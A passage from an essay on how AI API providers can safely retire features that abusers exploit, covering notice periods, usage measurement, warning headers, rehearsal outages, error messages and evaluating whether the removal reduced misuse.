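GitHub's *Deprecating password authentication* (2020) explains that its planned short outages, or "brownouts", were meant to set off customers' own alerts and help them find requests they had not updated. The outage on June 30 alerted a user of Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically. The user's bug report to Jenkins (2021) describes every build failing for several hours with a message that GitHub had temporarily disabled passwords. The user thought Jenkins was already using an access token. Everything worked again the next morning, which left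 six weeks to find the problem before GitHub stopped accepting passwords permanently.

Other people were just confused. One user, sglanger, had missed the announcement and complained in *Password "brownout"*, a thread on GitHub's forum, that the page linked in the error message didn't include the outage schedule. A GitHub employee agreed. Another user was willing to bet that far fewer people had read the announcement than had GitHub accounts.

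The thieves GitHub was guarding against were outsiders, and the customers who had to change their programs were the people the change protected. An AI provider may not have this advantage. Giving more than a year's notice is riskier when the abusers are customers themselves, because they will get the notice too.

### Measure use, then ship the replacement

A provider first has to decide how long to measure the feature's use. One month of data would miss a program that runs only at the end of the tax year, but measuring for a full year would delay the removal. The provider can avoid most of this problem by continuously recording the use of every risky feature, before it plans to remove any.

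Developers need these counts too. Anthropic lets customers download a record of their usage, broken down by model and by API key (the code that identifies a program to the API). The record shows a company which of its programs still use an old model, but not which ones send prefills. Adding a column for each feature due for removal would save developers a lot of searching.

The provider must next decide whether to wait until the replacement is finished. Waiting lets the misuse continue, but going ahead forces customers onto something that may not work. When OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would retire a large group of models, developers in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026) objected that the newer version of a text-to-speech model didn't follow instructions properly, and one of them switched to another company's speech model. Unless the misuse is severe, the notice period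 should start only when the replacement is out of beta.

Many companies deprecate parts of an API without naming a replacement. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (Yasmin, Tian and Yang, 2020) examined the published specifications of 1,368 web APIs. It found 219 that marked something as deprecated, and only 45% of these named a replacement for every operation affected.

### Announce a date

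A provider can set a fixed date for the removal or a condition, such as closing the feature once 95% of its users have moved. A condition protects customers if the replacement is worse than expected. But developers can't plan around it, and abusers who keep using the feature or developers who never update their programs can delay the removal indefinitely. A fixed date is therefore better, as long as the provider states in advance what would make it postpone. Microsoft's brief rollback of its macro block in July 2022 shows that even a large company may need to pause.

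A company often knows it will remove a feature before it knows when. GitHub handled this by announcing its plan a year ahead and the exact date eight months ahead.

The three providers promise very different amounts of notice.

| Provider | Notice for models | Notice for features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for general models, three for specialized variants, as little as two weeks for previews | No stated minimum |
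| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | No stated minimum |
| Google Cloud | 12 months for any service | 12 months for "material functionality" and for major changes that break existing programs |
| Google's Gemini API | Two weeks for previews | No separate promise |

OpenAI can retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons, but it promises to give as much notice as it reasonably can. It has often given long notice for whole products, even without a stated minimum. Customers had a year to leave its Assistants API and almost six months to leave Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents. Individual settings can disappear with much less warning, as logprobs did when OpenAI released a new model without them.

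Anthropic now gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, according to its *Model deprecations* page. An older version, *Model Deprecations*, set the minimum at six months. The current page treats request settings separately. A new model can reject a setting, and a new version of the API can remove it from every model.

Google Cloud's terms of service make the strongest written commitment, but they have wide exceptions. Google can skip the 12 months' notice to deal with a material security risk, to comply with the law, or to avoid a substantial economic or technical burden. It also doesn't have to give notice if it replaces the feature with something materially similar, or if the feature was never generally available. In October 2025, Google Cloud ended a way of calling tools in its coding assistant 12 days after deprecating it, and pointed customers to a newer agent mode. A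 developer who relies on an obscure setting can't be sure that Google considers it "material".

The provider must also announce which models will lose the feature. If only new models lose it, as with prefill, existing programs keep working until their developers choose to upgrade. But abusers can also stay on the old models, so this approach works best when the old models are much less capable than the new ones. Removing the feature from every model stops the misuse sooner but breaks far more programs.

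Even if a provider removes a feature only from new models, customers lose it when the last model that supports it is retired. Anthropic's customers who still used prefill on Sonnet 4.5 had 61 days between the retirement notice and the shutdown.

Anthropic removed the settings for randomness in another way. Anthropic's *API versions* states that the company preserves existing settings within each version of its API. The version dated October 21, 2026 rejects the randomness settings on every model, but developers who stay on the previous version can still use them on older models. This helps developers but does not prevent misuse, because abusers can also stay on the previous version.

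Whatever the scope of the removal, the notice has to be accurate. OpenAI's April 2026 email about model retirements included a widely used model that the company wasn't retiring. It also listed some models by a general name without making clear which exact versions would stop working. One developer responded by writing a machine-readable table of the retirement dates, which OpenAI could have supplied itself.

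### Close it to new users

After announcing a removal, a provider has little reason to let more people start depending on the feature. On June 6, 2024, OpenAI announced that it would retire one version of GPT-4. It closed that version to new users 11 days later but let existing users keep it for another year. Google is winding down subscriptions to its coding assistant even more gradually. It stopped selling new subscriptions after October 9, 2026, will stop adding users to existing ones after January 31, 2027, and will let monthly subscribers renew until the end of 2027.

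Closing a feature to new accounts before existing ones, as with preserved thinking, stops abusers from gaining access by opening new accounts, but it makes old accounts worth buying or stealing. It is also unfair to a new company whose established competitor can still use the feature. Both problems grow with time, so this stage should last months rather than years.

The provider can then close the feature to inactive accounts, as OpenAI did with fine-tuning. If the feature stores customers' work, the provider can also make that work read-only before deleting it. OpenAI scheduled a month in which customers of its evaluation platform could read their old tests but not change them.

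### Warn the people still using it

Providers usually warn customers by email, but the email goes to the person who opened the account, and that person may have left the company. A warning in the API's response reaches the program that uses the feature, but someone still has to read it.

There is a standard way to attach such a warning. Programs on the web communicate through a protocol called HTTP, and every response can carry headers, which are short lines of information about it. Dalal and Wilde (2025), in *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field*, define a header that gives the date of a deprecation, past or future. Wilde (2019), in *The Sunset HTTP Header Field*, defines one for the date on which an address will probably stop responding. Together they look like this:

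`Deprecation: @1688169599`  
`Sunset: Sun, 30 Jun 2024 23:59:59 UTC`

The number in the first line is June 30, 2023, written as seconds since the start of 1970. A provider can add a link to a page that explains the change. Neither header changes what the API does, and a program that doesn't check for them will keep sending requests until they fail.

These headers are a poor fit for features such as prefill or logit bias because they apply to a web address, and requests go to the same address whether or not they use the feature. A program that followed the standard would treat the whole chat interface as about to close. An AI provider would do better to include a plain warning in the body of the response only when a request uses the affected setting, naming the setting and the removal date.

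Few companies use automatic warnings. Yasmin and colleagues found that only three of the 219 APIs used headers or error codes to warn programs calling deprecated features. In a catalog of 787 specification files, API Evangelist's *Sunset* counts six providers that declare the Sunset header.

Many API providers don't appear to warn anyone before they make a breaking change. Yasmin and colleagues looked at 251 new API versions that broke existing programs, and for 87.3% of them, the previous version's specification had marked nothing as deprecated. Some of these providers may have given warning by email or blog post instead, which a study of specifications would mostly miss.

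Research on how developers respond comes mainly from code libraries, which are easier to study than web APIs. *Why and How Java Developers Break APIs* (2018) reviews several such studies. One study of Smalltalk programs found that some deprecations affected a large part of the community and that the messages explaining them needed improvement. Another found that Android's APIs changed faster than the apps that used them. A third found that 44% of 512 add-ons for the programming tool Eclipse depended on internal features that outsiders weren't supposed to use. Some developers hadn't read the documentation, while others knew the risk but wanted the extra abilities.

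Developers can ignore a library's warning and keep using an old copy, which they can't do with a web API. Those who depend on an API therefore have a stronger reason to respond to a warning, but only if it reaches them.

### Rehearse the shutdown

GitHub's outages reached people who had missed its emails and blog posts, but each one also interrupted real work. That may be acceptable when a programmer loses an afternoon, but may not be when a clinic's phone assistant stops working. Providers should announce outage times in advance, start with short outages, and let customers with a good reason opt out of the early ones.

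The hours of an outage matter more than GitHub seems to have realized. In 2020, its API was down from 07:00 to 10:00 and from 16:00 to 19:00 UTC on two days a month apart. A program that ran at the same time each day had about a one in four chance of running during an outage, and the second day didn't raise that chance because the hours were the same. A nightly backup at 02:00, for example, would have run without errors until the shutdown. Different hours on the second day would have raised the chance to one in two.

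GitHub later used longer outages when it stopped accepting login details inside web addresses. GitHub's *Brownout Notice* (2021) scheduled a 24-hour outage for June 9, and the final one, in August, lasted 48 hours. Outages that long would interrupt any program that runs daily. But all of these outages started on a Wednesday, so they would have missed a report that ran every Monday. A provider should vary the weekday as well as the hour.

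Developers can also test for a removal on their own schedule if the provider lets them. GitHub's customers could turn on two-factor authentication, which made their accounts reject passwords immediately. An AI provider could offer a switch that disables a feature for one account. Careful developers would find problems months early, and the planned outages would mainly affect those who hadn't tested.

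### Return a clear error

After the shutdown, the API can either reject requests that use the feature or ignore the setting and answer anyway. Ignoring the setting keeps more programs running and is fine when the setting made little difference. But a company that used logit bias to keep a word out of its replies would discover the change only when a customer saw the word.

Errors are easier to diagnose, but they can affect people who can't fix the program. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* describes one such case. Claude Code had added headers to its requests to turn on experimental features, and LiteLLM's software, which passes requests on to many AI providers, forwarded them unchanged. Anthropic accepted the headers, but other companies' cloud services rejected the requests, so people using Claude Code through those services got errors caused by headers they hadn't chosen to send.

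A provider should normally return an error whenever ignoring a removed setting would change the reply. Anthropic made a sensible exception for its randomness settings, which newer models reject under the older version of its API only if the developer has changed them from their defaults. For preserved thinking, developers can choose another compromise, in which the API drops the affected material and lists what it dropped.

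The message should name the setting, the replacement and the date of the change, and link to a page that explains all three. The provider should also schedule the change for a day when its customers will be at work. GitHub ended both kinds of password on a Friday, which caused problems for some customers over the weekend.

### When notice also warns abusers

Advance notice helps some abusers much more than others. A distiller can spend the notice period collecting outputs that will still be useful years later, whereas someone running a scam needs new text every week and gains only time to find another method. Malicious macros declined before Microsoft's block reached most users, which suggests that attackers may start looking for other methods as soon as they hear the announcement.

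A provider can reduce this advantage without surprising its honest customers. It can close the feature to new accounts on the day of the announcement and limit each existing account to roughly its usual volume during the notice period. A limit of 12,000 requests a day will hardly affect a business that sends 10,000, but it will prevent a distiller from sending a million from one account. Distillers with thousands of accounts could still collect a lot of data, so the provider has to keep looking for groups of accounts that act together.

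The provider can also withhold its evidence about the attack until it closes the feature. Developers need to know what will stop working and when, but not which prompts succeeded.

Even if the harm is serious enough to justify closing a feature without notice, the provider should first check whether it can stop the abusers individually. Under Google Cloud's terms, Google normally gives a customer who breaks its usage rules 24 hours to fix the problem, but it can suspend an account at once to protect its services or other customers. If ten accounts cause nearly all the harm, suspending them is faster than removing a feature and affects far fewer people.

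### Two timetables

Suppose criminals are using a feature to produce malware that is already shutting down hospitals, and they open new accounts as fast as the provider suspends the old ones. The provider could reasonably act on this schedule:

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| First hour | Suspend known abusers and close the feature to accounts that haven't used it in the past month |
| Within a day | Close it to everyone else, return a clear error, and email every recent user |
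| Days 2 to 7 | Restore it for customers the provider can vet, starting with those whose failure could endanger people |
| Week 2 | Publish a summary of the abuse and offer help with the replacement |
| Week 6 | Compare misuse by all routes with the level before the closure |
| Month 3 | Restore the feature, restrict it or publish the case for permanent removal |

The provider removes the feature without rehearsing the removal or notifying most honest users. It partly makes up for this by granting exceptions quickly and setting itself a deadline for its decision.

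Now suppose a feature lets competitors slowly work out a model's internal design. Nobody outside the company is in danger, and the provider has decided that no restriction would work nearly as well as removal. It can afford to follow every step:

| Month | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start counting use and watching for unusually heavy users |
| 2 | Release the replacement out of beta |
| 3 | Announce the date, close the feature to new accounts and limit existing ones to their usual volume |
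| 4 | Start adding a warning to every response that uses the feature |
| 6 | Hold outages of one hour at several times of day |
| 7 | Hold a 24-hour outage |
| 8 | Hold a 48-hour outage on different weekdays and contact the remaining users individually |
| 9 | Close the feature to everyone |
| 12 | Publish the results and decide whether to keep it closed |

This gives customers six months' notice, the same as OpenAI's minimum for its general models. A customer with a large product might want the 12 months that Google Cloud promises, and the provider could agree to that for a leak this minor. If someone found a much more damaging use for the leak in month 5, the provider could switch to the faster schedule. It should mention this in the original announcement so that developers know to start early.

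### Did the removal work?

Use of the feature will fall to zero after the shutdown whether or not the removal reduces misuse, so the provider needs to count misuse by every route it can observe. Suppose it had been finding 300 cases a month through the feature and 100 by other means. After the shutdown, it finds none through the feature and 250 by other means. The total has fallen from 400 to 250, or by 37.5%, but half of the misuse that went through the feature has moved elsewhere. If the provider had calculated beforehand that removal was worthwhile only when less than 40% moved, the removal has failed.

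Those counts are also uncertain, because the provider may be worse at detecting the new methods and can't see misuse that has moved to another company. The provider should have people review a random sample of requests before and after the shutdown, using the same criteria, rather than rely only on detectors built to catch the old attack.

Migration figures are just as easy to misread. If 1,000 companies used the feature and 900 no longer send requests that include it, those 900 may have adopted the replacement, dropped the product that relied on it or left for a competitor. The provider can tell these apart by tracking the same accounts for several months to see whether their overall use holds up. It should also ask some of the companies that left why they did.

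Errors should fall quickly in the days after the shutdown. If they stay level for weeks, either nobody is maintaining the programs or their developers don't understand the message. The number of accounts affected matters more than the number of errors, since a single abandoned program can retry the same request all day. Requests for help reveal problems that don't cause errors, such as worse replies. But a low number of requests doesn't prove the removal went well, because small customers may give up without asking for help.

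When a provider announces a removal, it should set a date for reconsidering the decision and keep the feature's code working until then. Otherwise it may find that the removal was a mistake but decide that rebuilding the feature would cost too much.
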